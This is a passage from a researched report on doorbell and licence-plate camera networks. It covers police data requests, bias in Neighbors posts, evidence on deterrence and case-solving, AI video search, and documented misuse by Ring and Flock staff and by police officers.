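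Legal demands, which owners cannot ignore, have grown quickly. Ring processed 536 search warrants in 2019 and gave at least some information in response to 423 of them, according to Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests*. In 2020 it received about 1,600. According to IAPP's *Ring reports it provided record amount of doorbell footage to authorities*, legal demands rose another 65 percent in 2021, and more than 85 percent of them were search warrants. Gizmodo reports that governments made more than 2,000 requests for information in the first half of 2023, and that Ring handed over video in 40 percent of cases, or roughly 800. Because the sources count slightly different things, they are better evidence of the trend's direction than of its exact rate. The 11 emergency disclosures in early 2022 are few by comparison.

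Police also asked Ring 2,774 times in 2021 to preserve a user's account data while they sought a legal order. Ring will preserve the data for up to 90 days and can extend this to 180. Ring may therefore keep recordings longer than the retention period an owner chose, even if the owner chose a short one to limit what police could obtain.

### Who posts, and about whom

Posts on Neighbors are public, so researchers have been able to study them in much more detail than police requests. *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell* (Calacci, Shen and Pentland, 2022) mapped doorbell camera use across the continental United States from more than 870,000 posts that Dan Calacci had collected. Over 650,000 users wrote these posts between November 2016 and February 2020. The researchers estimated which features of a county predict use of the app, using a regression that allows for similarities between nearby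 places. They then examined Los Angeles more closely with a topic analysis of posts and an experimental survey.

One study of a doorbell-camera app found that users often presented the people in their videos as criminal or suspicious. A neighbourhood's racial make-up significantly affected how much its residents posted. The study also reports "some evidence" that white neighbourhoods bordering non-white areas use the app for racial gatekeeping, which means watching and challenging people who residents think don't belong there.

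The Markup describes a somewhat different pattern in Calacci's data, where homeowners and people in white areas surrounded by other white areas were more likely to post. This suggests more posting in the interior of white districts, while the other result points to their edges. Both could be right, because how much people post is a separate question from what they use the posts for. Calacci also found more posting in majority-white neighbourhoods where residents often called the city to have homeless encampments cleared.

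The national analysis predicts use of the Neighbors app. It does not show which police departments signed up with Ring or how often they asked for video. Posts are also a rough guide to where the cameras are, because people can join the app without owning a camera and many owners never post.

The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* (2023) traced posts as far as police inboxes. Reporters and students asked police in 25 large cities for every alert that Neighbors had emailed to officers. Seven departments initially supplied data. The most complete set came from the Los Angeles police and contained 202,552 emails from July 2020 to September 2022. After the team removed duplicates and emails that weren't alerts, 13,053 alerts remained. Each went to about 15 officers on average, and some went to as many as 60.

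The team read a random sample of 1,000 alerts three times and compared them with California's criminal codes. Over 30 percent did not describe a crime, although Ring's staff had told police that the system forwarded only posts that users had classified as crime. Of the alerts, 38 percent were about theft, 16 percent about suspicious behaviour, 12 percent about confusing events, and 2 percent about a lost person or pet. Police received, for example, one man's post about a friend's missing Yorkshire terrier. The sampling error for 1,000 alerts is about three percentage points either way, but deciding from a few lines of text whether something was a crime probably introduces more uncertainty than that.

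Friedman and colleagues viewed the crime posts they audited more favourably. The vast majority showed someone committing the offence that the post described, and unsupported serious accusations were rare. The findings may differ because Friedman's team reviewed posts on the app, while The Markup's team classified the titles and descriptions in police emails.

In this period, Ring removed the app's "Stranger" and "Suspicious" categories, under which one Los Angeles resident had warned neighbours in 2018 about a "Hispanic man with sleeping bag". It also told its human moderators, who already checked every post, to reject posts about some kinds of innocent behaviour, such as opening a mailbox. The share of posts labelled Crime fell from 30 percent in 2020 to 20 percent in October 2021, while Safety rose from 26 to 43.5 percent. Part of that shift happened because Ring moved some of the old suspicious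 posts into Safety. Friedman and colleagues point out that moderators can't correct for bias in whom people decide to post about, since that bias may not be visible in a post.

### Do wealthier areas post more?

The Markup also compared income with posting rates on Neighbors in the 25 cities, using Calacci's data for 2019. Richer areas posted significantly more in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Fresno and Houston. In 13 cities there was no significant relationship, and in five the poorer areas posted more. The published account does not explain the other three cities.

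In Los Angeles, the richest areas had 3.5 Neighbors posts per 1,000 residents and the poorest had 0.5, even though the poorest had far more reported simple assaults (8.7 per 1,000 residents, against 2.4). Car break-ins are a better comparison, because Neighbors users often post about them, while doorbell cameras record few of the places where assaults happen. Break-ins showed no significant link with income. Differences in crime therefore don't seem to explain why people in richer areas post more. Differences in camera ownership might, since the analysis counted posts per resident rather than per camera.

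None of these studies followed a post to a police stop or an arrest, so their figures don't establish unequal policing. Officers who read alerts mainly from wealthy white districts may well spend more time on the people whom residents there find suspicious. The nearest evidence concerns another programme, in which Los Angeles police invited the public to report possible signs of terrorism. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, found that close to 60 percent of those reports came from mostly white communities and that about half were unfounded. The Los Angeles police told The Markup that they "do not 'work with' RING".

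### Owners, delivery workers and passers-by

Ring says that sharing is voluntary and that Community Requests are public and searchable so that anyone can check them. It also says that both agencies and users can see ordinary posts in the feed, according to The Markup's *Amazon's Neighborhood Watch Might Be Turning Police Officers Into Reddit Moderators* (2023). But users may not realize that the app also emails posts to detectives. The Markup contacted 24 people whose posts had gone to the Los Angeles police. Three replied, and none of them had known. One called it "not cool", another didn't care, and the third was delighted. Three replies are too few to show what most owners think, but they do show that people who are unaware of police access don't necessarily object to it.

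Delivery workers appear on doorbell cameras more than almost anyone, and they cannot avoid the door. *At the Digital Doorstep* (2022), a study by Aiha Nguyen and Eve Zelickson for the research institute Data & Society, argues that the cameras let customers act as supervisors who watch how drivers behave and report or shame them online. The study relies on interviews, so it can describe how this happens but not how common it is. It is mainly about customers and employers, but it is relevant to police partnerships because customers who record a delivery to check on a parcel can later give the footage to police who request it, and the driver has no say in the recording or the sharing.

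Other passers-by are in much the same position. Markey asked how Ring would get informed consent for face recognition from everyone its cameras record. Amazon answered that it reminds customers to follow laws that may require consent. It said people who want a recording deleted should contact the camera's owner, because the owner is best placed to find it. That might work for a visitor who knows the household, but someone who walked past 40 doorbells would have to guess which ones had recorded them and ask at each house.

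Critics often argue that such cameras also discourage people from attending a protest or walking down certain streets. That may be true, but the studies of posts and requests cannot test it because they include only people who appeared or posted. Testing it would require surveying the people filmed or comparing their behavior before and after cameras are installed.

### Which findings still apply to AI search?

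Most of this research predates AI search of doorbell video. The posts Calacci studied end in February 2020, the audit's figures in 2021 and the Los Angeles emails in 2022. When the auditors wrote, Ring offered no face recognition.

The small number of downloads in 2021 is the most outdated finding. Friedman and colleagues took it as a sign that police were not collecting video in bulk. But at the time, officers had to watch each clip themselves, which gave them a reason to take only a few, and Ring deleted any shared clip that police had not downloaded within 30 days. Under Community Requests, owners send clips straight to a storage system that the agency controls. Unwatched clips can now stay there for as long as the agency's rules allow, and police could later use software to search them along with clips from other cases.

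The limits on each request matter more for the mosaic problem than the number of requests. A request limited to twelve hours of video from half a square mile can show part of someone's day, but not a month of their life. At the audit's average clip length, the Brown University clips would have totaled about two hours, which a detective could watch in a morning without software. An agency could build a larger record if it kept clips from hundreds of requests and searched them together. Ring's public log would show each request, but not that search. Even in 2021, the auditors could not find out how often police ran face recognition or plate-reading software on the clips they received.

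The evidence on who posts applies less directly to AI search. A neighbourhood with many active users probably still has many cameras, so a search of the whole network would cover its residents and visitors more fully than those elsewhere. But a post depends on someone deciding that a stranger looks suspicious, whereas software can scan everyone on camera. That could remove some of the bias in what people choose to report, but it could also introduce new errors. The models that Jain and colleagues tested, for example, recommended calling the police about harmless clips.

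The two kinds of judgement could also combine. Jain and colleagues note that Amazon has filed patents that describe a database of "suspicious persons" whom software would identify by face in Ring videos. The patents do not show that Amazon has built one. Ring's current face feature, Familiar Faces, is off by default. When an owner turns it on, it also processes the faces of people the owner has not tagged, though Amazon says it deletes their data after 30 days. If a company did build such a database from users' reports, every camera on the network could flag a person because one neighbour had found them suspicious.

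## Do these networks prevent or solve crime?

People who defend pooled private cameras claim that visible cameras deter thieves and that footage helps police solve crimes. Their newest claim is that AI search solves crimes that police could not have solved with the same footage and no software. Researchers have to test the deterrence claim by comparing places with and without cameras, and the other two by comparing similar cases in which detectives did and didn't have the footage or the search software.

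### Do doorbell cameras deter burglars?

Ring's early sales pitch to cities relied on a pilot in Wilshire Park, a Los Angeles neighbourhood where it installed about 40 doorbells starting in May 2015. Ring announced that burglaries had fallen 55 percent compared with surrounding areas. MIT Technology Review's *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) tried to check this figure, but Ring would not share its data or method. The Los Angeles police's own ten-month analysis found a fall of 21 percent, which they adjusted to 42 percent because burglaries had risen nearby. Yet in public data for the three police districts containing the doorbells, burglaries rose during both the period Ring used and the one the police used.

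Those districts may not match the test area exactly, so the public data doesn't disprove Ring's figure. But with only 40 doorbells in one neighbourhood, a few more or fewer burglaries could produce a large percentage change. Any benefit seems to have been brief, since Wilshire Park had more burglaries in 2017 than in any of the previous seven years. The homeowners' association in neighbouring Country Club Park said Ring ran a parallel test there with 200 devices. Ring never published the results, and burglaries there rose three years in a row.

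Ring also reported that burglaries had fallen by more than half between April and July 2018 in the two Newark neighbourhoods where it had donated devices. In the same months, burglaries fell by up to 65 percent in other parts of the city.

West Valley City, Utah, tested video doorbells by giving them to about a tenth of households in an area of 764 homes and using 754 neighbouring homes as a control group. Over the year to August 2018, burglaries fell 41 percent in the area with doorbells and 50 percent in the control area. This is weak evidence that doorbells don't help, because the test was small, the two areas were next to each other, and Ring had offered discounts to residents of both.

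Later checks also found little effect. CNET compared property crime in three of Ring's earliest partner cities in the 12 months before and after they joined and saw minimal impact, according to Techdirt's *Ring Continues To Insist Its Cameras Reduce Crime*. Undark's *Do Video Doorbells Really Help to Deter Crime?* (2023) describes an MIT Media Lab paper, co-written by Dan Calacci, that suggested little or no effect on crime in Los Angeles. There appears to be no randomized trial of doorbell cameras, so a small effect remains possible.

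Evidence from thieves is mixed. *Cute videos, but little evidence* (Farivar, 2020), an NBC News investigation, describes an academic study of 67 porch videos from YouTube in which most of the thieves seemed unbothered by the camera. Such videos can't measure deterrence, though, because thieves who see the camera and leave are unlikely to appear in them. Police in Cape Coral, Florida, told Farivar that arrested burglars had said they look for Ring cameras.

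### What studies of other cameras suggest

Researchers have tested plate readers and closed-circuit television (CCTV) with stronger methods. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, describe their 2026 working paper on fixed plate readers in City Journal. They recorded the month when each of 216 police agencies switched on its first camera and compared crime in those agencies' jurisdictions with crime in jurisdictions without the cameras. In the article, they put the number of comparison agencies at about 1,800, while Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny* gives 3,108.

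Over the following year, vehicle theft fell about 11 percent relative to the comparison group, with the effect concentrated where theft had been worst, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). Other property crime did not fall as much, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation. According to the report, Flock supplied the installation dates but did not fund the study.

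This is probably the best evidence that pooled cameras prevent a crime, but it may overstate their effect. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, which could itself reduce theft. A department may also buy cameras after an unusually bad year, when theft would have fallen back anyway. That would explain the larger drop in the worst-hit places just as well as a real effect of the cameras would.

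Two older randomized experiments tested plate readers on patrol cars. Neither found a fall in vehicle theft, although police in the Arizona experiment recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests.

The main systematic review of ordinary cameras is by Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and two colleagues (2019). It combined 76 studies from 1977 to 2017 that compared crime before and after installation in an area with cameras and a control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarizes the result as a modest but statistically significant reduction in crime, with the largest and most consistent effects in car parks. Crime moved elsewhere in only six of the 50 studies that checked for this, and the benefit spread to nearby areas in 15. The Victorian Government in Australia, which counts 80 evaluations in the review, says cameras may reduce some types of crime, including vehicle, property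 and drug crime, but advises against relying on cameras alone in city centres.

More recently, *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that crime in Chinese cities fell faster between 2014 and 2019 where camera networks were denser, especially crime in public view. Cities with more crime may install more cameras, which would hide any benefit in a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used the presence of local camera manufacturers, which makes a city more likely to install cameras for reasons unrelated to crime. This method works only if having a camera factory doesn't affect crime in some other way, such as by making a city richer.

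These findings apply only partly to doorbells. The CCTV review includes residential areas, where crime also fell. But CCTV works best when someone watches the screens, and nobody watches most doorbell feeds. A doorbell is also harder to notice than a camera on a pole. Criminologist Read Hayes, who studies package theft for a group of retailers, told Farivar that Ring's discreet design weakens its deterrent effect.

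### How often footage solves a case

Farivar interviewed 40 police agencies in eight states that had worked with Ring for at least three months. Thirteen said Ring footage had led to no arrests, 13 confirmed some arrests, two offered estimates, and 12 didn't know. Fort Lauderdale, which had 728 residential burglaries in the first eleven months of 2019, counted six arrests in nearly two years. Houston, which has about 16,000 burglaries a year, estimated more than 100 arrests. Most of the arrests police connected to Ring were for minor property crimes, including the theft of a $13 book.

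None of the 40 agencies consistently recorded when footage had helped, so the survey mainly shows how little police knew about its usefulness. It supports the modest conclusion that doorbell video had not transformed police work by early 2020. Ten of the 13 agencies with no arrests still valued the partnership because they thought it improved relations with residents.

Researchers can also look at the clearance rate, the number of cases police clear in a period divided by the number of crimes reported. Police usually clear a case by arresting someone, but they can also clear it for other reasons, such as the suspect's death. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) used FBI data to compare these rates with the growth of the city's Fusus network. Police could open 3,300 cameras directly in November 2021 and 28,626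 in July 2026.

| Crime in Atlanta | Clearance rate, 2021 | Clearance rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Robbery | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Burglary | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Theft from a vehicle | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The figures make a very large benefit unlikely, but estimating what would have happened with fewer cameras would require a comparison city. Other causes can also change clearance rates a great deal. For example, the clearance rate for vehicle theft fell to 3.9 percent in 2024, after a weakness in Kia cars made them easy to steal. Even the basic numbers are in dispute, since Atlanta's police chief gave a homicide clearance rate of 77.55 percent for 2025.

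The head of the Atlanta Police Foundation, which helps run the network, said in May 2026 that the city's major homicide cases "are mostly all solved through the camera network". That could be true even though the clearance rate didn't rise, because detectives may now use cameras in cases they would once have solved with witnesses or phone records.

Researchers studying plate readers have also had trouble separating the cameras' effect from that of other factors. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police solved more vehicle thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but Reason Foundation notes that the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once researchers accounted for differences between the cases. In Atlantic City, police solved a larger share of shootings after the cameras were installed, but that increase could also have been due to chance.

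Mourtgos and Adams found that vehicle theft clearances rose about 16 percent, though the rise began in the months before the cameras' recorded start date. For a department at the 2023 national clearance rate of 8.2 percent, an increase of that size would raise the rate to only about 9.5 percent.

### What vendors count as a solved case

In February 2024, Flock Safety claimed in *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* that its technology helps solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, or more than 700,000 crimes a year. Flock employees did the study, and two academics oversaw it. One of the academics later questioned its methods, according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

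Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) gives a newer estimate, based on a survey of nearly 700 customer agencies. Of these, 307 estimated the share of their solved cases in which Flock had helped. After weighting the answers by each agency's number of cases, the company put the share at 20 percent. It also estimated that Flock had "supported" about a million cases in 2025, including unsolved cases in which officers had run a search. Flock calls these "directional estimates". Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that the technology had "solved" a million crimes, but CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* points out that the company's method does not support this claim.

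Flock's online hub also lists more than 3,000 cases in which police used its products to find suspects, stolen vehicles or missing people, according to Roebuck's *From missing children to homicide suspects* (2026). The list can show that searches can help, and in what kinds of case. It can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it leaves out searches that found nothing or pointed to the wrong person. It also can't show how many of the cases police would have solved anyway.

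Suppose detectives with access to a network solve 300 of 1,000 robberies, and the footage played some part in all 300. A vendor could truthfully publish 300 success stories. But if detectives without access solve 280 of 1,000 similar robberies, the network accounts for only about 20 of the 300, and nobody could tell from the stories which 20.

Comparing cases with and without footage wouldn't be enough to show that footage helps solve crimes. Detectives look harder for video after a serious crime, and they also put more work into the rest of the investigation. That extra work could explain a higher success rate in cases with footage.

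### Does AI search solve more cases?

Langley told Fortune that every day Flock helps solve crimes that "would otherwise go unsolved". None of the studies above tests whether search software does this. Mourtgos and Adams measured what happened after an agency switched on its first camera, which gave officers both live alerts and a searchable archive. Alerts are especially useful for vehicle theft, because police usually know the stolen car's plate. The 11 percent fall is therefore weak evidence about retrospective search, and even weaker evidence about searching doorbell video for a person.

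Accuracy tests of the software don't show whether these networks prevent or solve crime either, because a detective could get an accurate result quickly and still have no case. *Eagle Eyes* (McInerney, 2026), a law journal article about Chicago's network of more than 40,000 cameras, says the effectiveness of such networks "has not been adequately studied", particularly in the largest US cities.

AI search would plausibly help solve some crimes. Jack Harvey, a Houston police lieutenant, complained to Farivar that a doorbell clip often shows "one unknown person in a city of two-and-a-half million people". Software that finds the same person on another camera, getting into a car with a legible plate, could turn that clip into a lead. But Harvey said his department had more evidence that could solve cases than investigators to pursue it. Search software could save those investigators hours of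 viewing, or it could add to the leads they have no time to check.

### The Guthrie case

Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, on 1 February 2026. Investigators have video of an armed, masked person tampering with her doorbell camera. Nine months later, they had not named a main suspect or a person of interest, according to CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026).

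The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has said that investigators may have lost valuable doorbell footage because of delays in involving the bureau, Moorman reports in *Nancy Guthrie case* (2026). If so, preserving footage faster might have helped more than better software. Police also detained two men during the investigation. Miller reports in *Men detained in Nancy Guthrie investigation seek millions from sheriff's office* (2026) that the men want millions of dollars from the sheriff's department for what they call unlawful arrests at gunpoint.

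In August, Langley said that Flock's cameras would have solved the disappearance (Boggs, 2026, *Flock founder says technology would have helped find Nancy Guthrie*). Ring's founder had made a similar claim about home cameras in March. Both men sell the cameras they say would have helped, and neither claim can be tested. Plate readers might have helped if the person came by car, passed a camera and used a plate that could be traced to them. More doorbell cameras might have shown the same clothing on a nearby street, though a mask would still have hidden the face.

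The case shows that a camera can record a suspect at the scene without revealing who the suspect is. In the Brown University investigation, doorbell footage helped police piece together the gunman's movements before and after the attack, according to the Royal Examiner, and a plate search led to a name. Neither case is enough to show whether doorbell video is useful in general.

### What would a sound trial measure?

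A trial of whether cameras deter crime would assign them to places at random, because people who choose to buy a doorbell camera may be more worried about crime or already have better locks. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told MIT Technology Review that such a trial would ideally cover dozens of separate districts, with many more doorbells than Ring's pilot and over a longer period.

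A trial of AI search would randomize cases instead. Detectives would have the same footage in every case, but software would randomly choose the cases in which they could also use AI search. Police would be unlikely to withhold the tool in a kidnapping, so the trial could include only car thefts and burglaries, or let detectives use AI search in the remaining cases after a few weeks.

If police clear 10 percent of vehicle thefts and AI search raises that to 12 percent, such a trial would need about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Atlanta has recorded roughly 3,450 vehicle thefts a year since late 2020, so filling both groups there would take a little over two years. Detecting an increase from 10 to 15 percent would require only about 700 cases per group.

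The trial should count every case opened, including those in which nobody ran a search, because detectives may search only when a case already looks promising. It should record the searches run in each case, the leads they produced, and the arrests and convictions that followed. Arrests come sooner than convictions, but a rise in arrests without a rise in convictions could mean that police were arresting more innocent people.

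Mistaken leads should be counted separately, including everyone whom officers investigated, stopped or charged because of a search and later cleared. The software's accuracy figures would miss some of these cases. In Bow Mar, Colorado, a Flock camera correctly recorded a truck like Chrisanna Elser's in town around the time someone stole a package. According to Reason Foundation, an officer used that record to issue her a summons and declined to look at dashcam and doorbell footage that showed she wasn't involved. Elser spent two weeks gathering evidence before the police dropped the case.

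Researchers should also publish their plan before the trial and report the results from every site. Otherwise a company could announce a large fall in burglaries in one neighbourhood and leave out the results from others.

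## What abuse has been documented?

People with access to these systems have used them to watch women in their bedrooms or to follow a former partner's car, and some police agencies have run searches that broke local rules. These cases differ from that of an officer who follows up a false match while using the system for its intended purpose. Nearly all the documented police cases involve license plate readers, while the best-documented case involving home cameras concerns the manufacturer's staff.

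### Company staff

In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Ring of letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. Its main example was an employee who spent three months in 2017 watching thousands of recordings from cameras in women's bedrooms and bathrooms. CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges* puts the number of women at 81 or more. He found the cameras by searching for names such as "Master Bedroom". Ring fired him after a female colleague reported him, although a supervisor had at first dismissed her complaint, according to PhillyVoice.

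Ring later restricted access to customers' videos, but it could not determine how many other employees had watched them improperly because it had not monitored who opened which videos. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had previously said it fired four employees for watching users' videos inappropriately.

The FTC also faulted Ring's defences against hackers, who got into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers. Some hackers used the cameras' speakers to threaten families or taunt children with racist slurs. Ring settled the case for $5.8 million. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the settlement, according to The Record, but it said publicly that it disagreed with them and had fixed the problems years earlier. Security Magazine's *FTC issues refunds to Ring customers following privacy settlement* reports that the FTC has since announced more than $5.6 million in refunds to customers.

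The employee made his searches long before Ring offered AI search, and he watched indoor cameras, which Search Party does not scan. Still, he found some of the most private video in the archive just by searching camera names. Software that can search the images themselves could find such video even if the owner had not labelled the room.

More recently, Flock's sales staff used cameras in Dunwoody, Georgia, to demonstrate the company's products to police departments elsewhere. Jason Hunyar, a resident, discovered this by requesting the access logs under public records law. The cameras included some in a school, a playground, and the pool and children's gymnastics room of a Jewish community centre, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*, published by Have I Been Flocked, a site that campaigns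 against the cameras, dates one viewing of the gymnastics room to 30 September 2025.

In *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*, Hunyar accused Flock staff of spying. Flock called the accusation false and said the city of Dunwoody had authorized demonstrations using its cameras. Flock nevertheless agreed to stop using the city's cameras for demonstrations, and said it would train staff to use only cameras in more public places, such as retail car parks. Dunwoody renewed its contract with Flock.

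Nothing published suggests that Flock's staff had any motive beyond selling the product, but the company's website had told customers that nobody from Flock was "accessing or monitoring your footage". It is unclear whether the community centre had agreed to the demonstrations or only the city had.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

Marci Bakely's former boyfriend, Michael Steffman, was the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta. He texted her about her trips to the shops or the doctor, sometimes within minutes, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Bakely paid mechanics to look for a tracker on her car. In July 2024 Steffman told her he had used Flock, and she believed him when he said he had done so only once.

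Bakely learned of the searches through Have I Been Flocked, which lets people look up a plate in police search logs that agencies have released. Steffman had searched for her car and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times. In August 2025 a judge refused Bakely a restraining order for lack of evidence. State agents arrested Steffman three months later on charges that included stalking. He died in April 2026, before trial.

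Officers can draw conclusions about a person's movements even when the cameras record nothing. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic, then texted her that he had verified she had not. He had labelled his searches "welfare" checks, according to the criminal complaint. He has pleaded not guilty.

In Lufkin, Texas, Zachary Klein ran about 25,000 unauthorized searches, many of them to track his ex-girlfriend, her relatives and men she had dated. Money Talks News' *One of Nation's Most Prolific Flockers Sent to Prison for Misuse* (2026), a republished USA TODAY story, reports that he pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts and was sentenced to five years in prison. His misconduct also put an unrelated manslaughter case at risk.

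The table below shows the several ways these cases came to light. It also draws on *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026), which lists incidents involving automated license plate readers, and *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026).

| Place and date | Act | How it came to light | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kechi, Kansas, 2022 | A lieutenant tracked his estranged wife | She showed investigators his texts | Guilty plea, 18 months' probation | The Washington Post |
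| Milwaukee, 2025 | An officer allegedly searched almost 180 times for a woman he was dating and her ex | The victims checked Have I Been Flocked | Resigned, pleaded not guilty | Institute for Justice, The Marshall Project |
| Jerome County, Idaho, 2025 | The sheriff searched for his wife's car hundreds of times | A prosecutor complained to the state attorney general | Resigned, no charges | The Washington Post |
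| Niceville, Florida, 2025 | An officer ran 192 improper searches, some for a colleague he had dated | Internal audit | No-contest plea, probation | The Washington Post |
| Bibb County, Georgia, 2026 | Three deputies allegedly tracked people they had relationships with | Flock's auditing software | Arrested and charged | Kantra |
| Pinellas County, Florida, 2026 | A deputy allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date | Reporters noticed a pattern in the logs | Arrested | Institute for Justice |

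The Idaho sheriff said he had been testing the system's reliability. The state's attorney general said his office could not prove a crime, and that misusing a plate reader is not in itself a crime under Idaho law.

Other officers sometimes knew about the abuse. In Orange City, Florida, an officer saw that a colleague had a picture of his ex-girlfriend's car on his screen and told him to stop because he could get in trouble, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. The colleague later pleaded no contest to unauthorized use of computers and received five years' probation.

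### How many cases are there?

By early August 2026, the Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with, or accused of, misusing plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the officer had spied on a wife, girlfriend, ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The broadcaster InvestigateTV counted more than 70 cases of misuse of Flock alone, according to WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands*. USA TODAY says its reporting led agencies to arrest, fire, suspend or investigate at least 27 employees.

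The Institute for Justice has the longest list of incidents involving license plate readers. It had 170 entries in late August, according to *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026), and has since grown to 279. Not all of the incidents involve stalking, or even officers breaking the rules. When the list had 197 entries, fewer than 60 described stalking, and about 30 described misread plates or officers' mistakes. Most of the rest described personal searches of other or unstated kinds, including officers looking up their own cars, and a smaller group described improper data sharing.

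The list's rapid growth reflects better detection more than worse behaviour. In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, optional software that alerts supervisors to suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car or searches by an off-duty officer. Georgia departments that checked found many cases. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that Savannah fired six police employees and DeKalb County suspended eight. Georgia has about 3 percent of the US population but accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in August. Rather than a tenfold difference in officers' honesty, this probably reflects Georgia's specific criminal law against misuse, the state bureau that investigates it, and the departments that ran the audits.

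Only about one in four agencies had turned on Audit Assistance by August. Flock has said every police customer must adopt accountability tools by the end of 2026, so the number of known cases will probably keep rising even if officers misuse the system less.

Flock's defenders point to the number of people with access. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number" and credited the company with exposing them. Flock has 140,000 active users, so the Post's 50 cases amount to about one per 2,800 users. But that figure includes only users who were caught, and most agencies had not yet run the check that caught so many in Georgia.

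Sources also disagree about how misuse is usually discovered. Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* says that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of its stalking cases, and that most emerged after victims complained. InvestigateTV found that agencies credited internal audits with uncovering most of its cases. Differences between the two groups of cases may explain much of this. Stalking victims often have texts or confrontations to report, while nobody outside the department would notice an officer looking up a cousin. Many of InvestigateTV's cases also date from the summer of 2026, when departments had begun using the new software.

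Flock says its logs are a key safeguard because nobody can alter them afterwards, according to HeySoCal's *The troubling personal side of public surveillance*. But an unaltered log is of little use if the officer didn't type a meaningful reason for the search. In Norfolk, where two drivers are suing the city over its cameras, officers entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". Others entered "LMAO" and "idk", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026). A campaign group in Joplin, Missouri, found that officers had linked fewer than 3 percent of searches there to a criminal case.

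A log also identifies the account used for a search, but that account may not belong to the person searching. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to look for his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access.

### Police agencies

Cases involving whole agencies are harder to classify, because the agency usually says that the search was proper police work.

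The main example involving doorbell cameras comes from Los Angeles, where police used Ring's request system to ask owners for footage after the protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020. EFF obtained the emails through a public records request and published them in February 2021. The police wrote that they wanted to identify people who had injured others, looted or damaged property. Ring said its rules barred requests about lawful activities such as protests. Police may reasonably investigate those crimes, but footage of the street would also show people who had come only to march. It is not known how much video owners sent, or whether police kept or searched the parts that showed no crime.

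In May 2025 a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched about 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who allegedly had a medication abortion. 404 Media found the search in audit logs, where the deputy had given the abortion as the reason. The sheriff said the woman's family feared she might bleed to death, and Flock called it a missing-person search.

Records that EFF and 404 Media published that October undermine this account. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. The prosecutors told them they could not. The Institute for Justice says the deputy acted at the request of the woman's abusive partner. A welfare check doesn't require advice on criminal charges, though deputies may also have worried about her health.

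Audit logs have also exposed searches for immigration enforcement in places that prohibit them. The Institute for Justice's list includes these cases:

- More than 140 agencies searched the cameras of Dayton, Ohio, for immigration purposes over several years, against city policy.
- An audit by the Illinois Secretary of State in August 2025 found that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to the state's plate data, which violated state law.
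- In Richmond, Virginia, an administrator gave an account to a federal firearms analyst, who then used it for immigration searches that department policy did not allow.

After the Illinois audit, Flock said it had paused its pilot programmes with federal immigration and border agencies. It also says each police agency owns its data and decides who may search it. Both statements may be accurate, but a city that shares its data with thousands of agencies can do little to check why each one is searching it.

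EFF analyzed the logs and found hundreds of searches connected with political protests between December 2024 and October 2025. Some may have concerned real crimes, since police can type "protest" when looking for someone who committed an assault at one. Searches related to Romani people are harder to defend. Techdirt reports that more than 80 agencies used stereotyped terms for Romani people as search reasons, often without mentioning a suspected crime.

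Police have also searched for individual critics. In Akron, Ohio, staff tracked a prominent activist and gave "activist recording" as the reason, in breach of department policy. Bob Sklar, who films police and criticizes his local government in North Manchester, Indiana, found 63 searches for his plate over about a year. Some covered as many as 98,000 cameras, and some went back 30 days. Sklar says an officer once asked how his trip to Philadelphia had been. He has not been charged with a crime, and he now takes back roads into town. The county sheriff's office told InvestigateTV that its searches were meant to keep officers safe during traffic stops. Indiana has no state law on plate readers, so the searches appear to have been legal.

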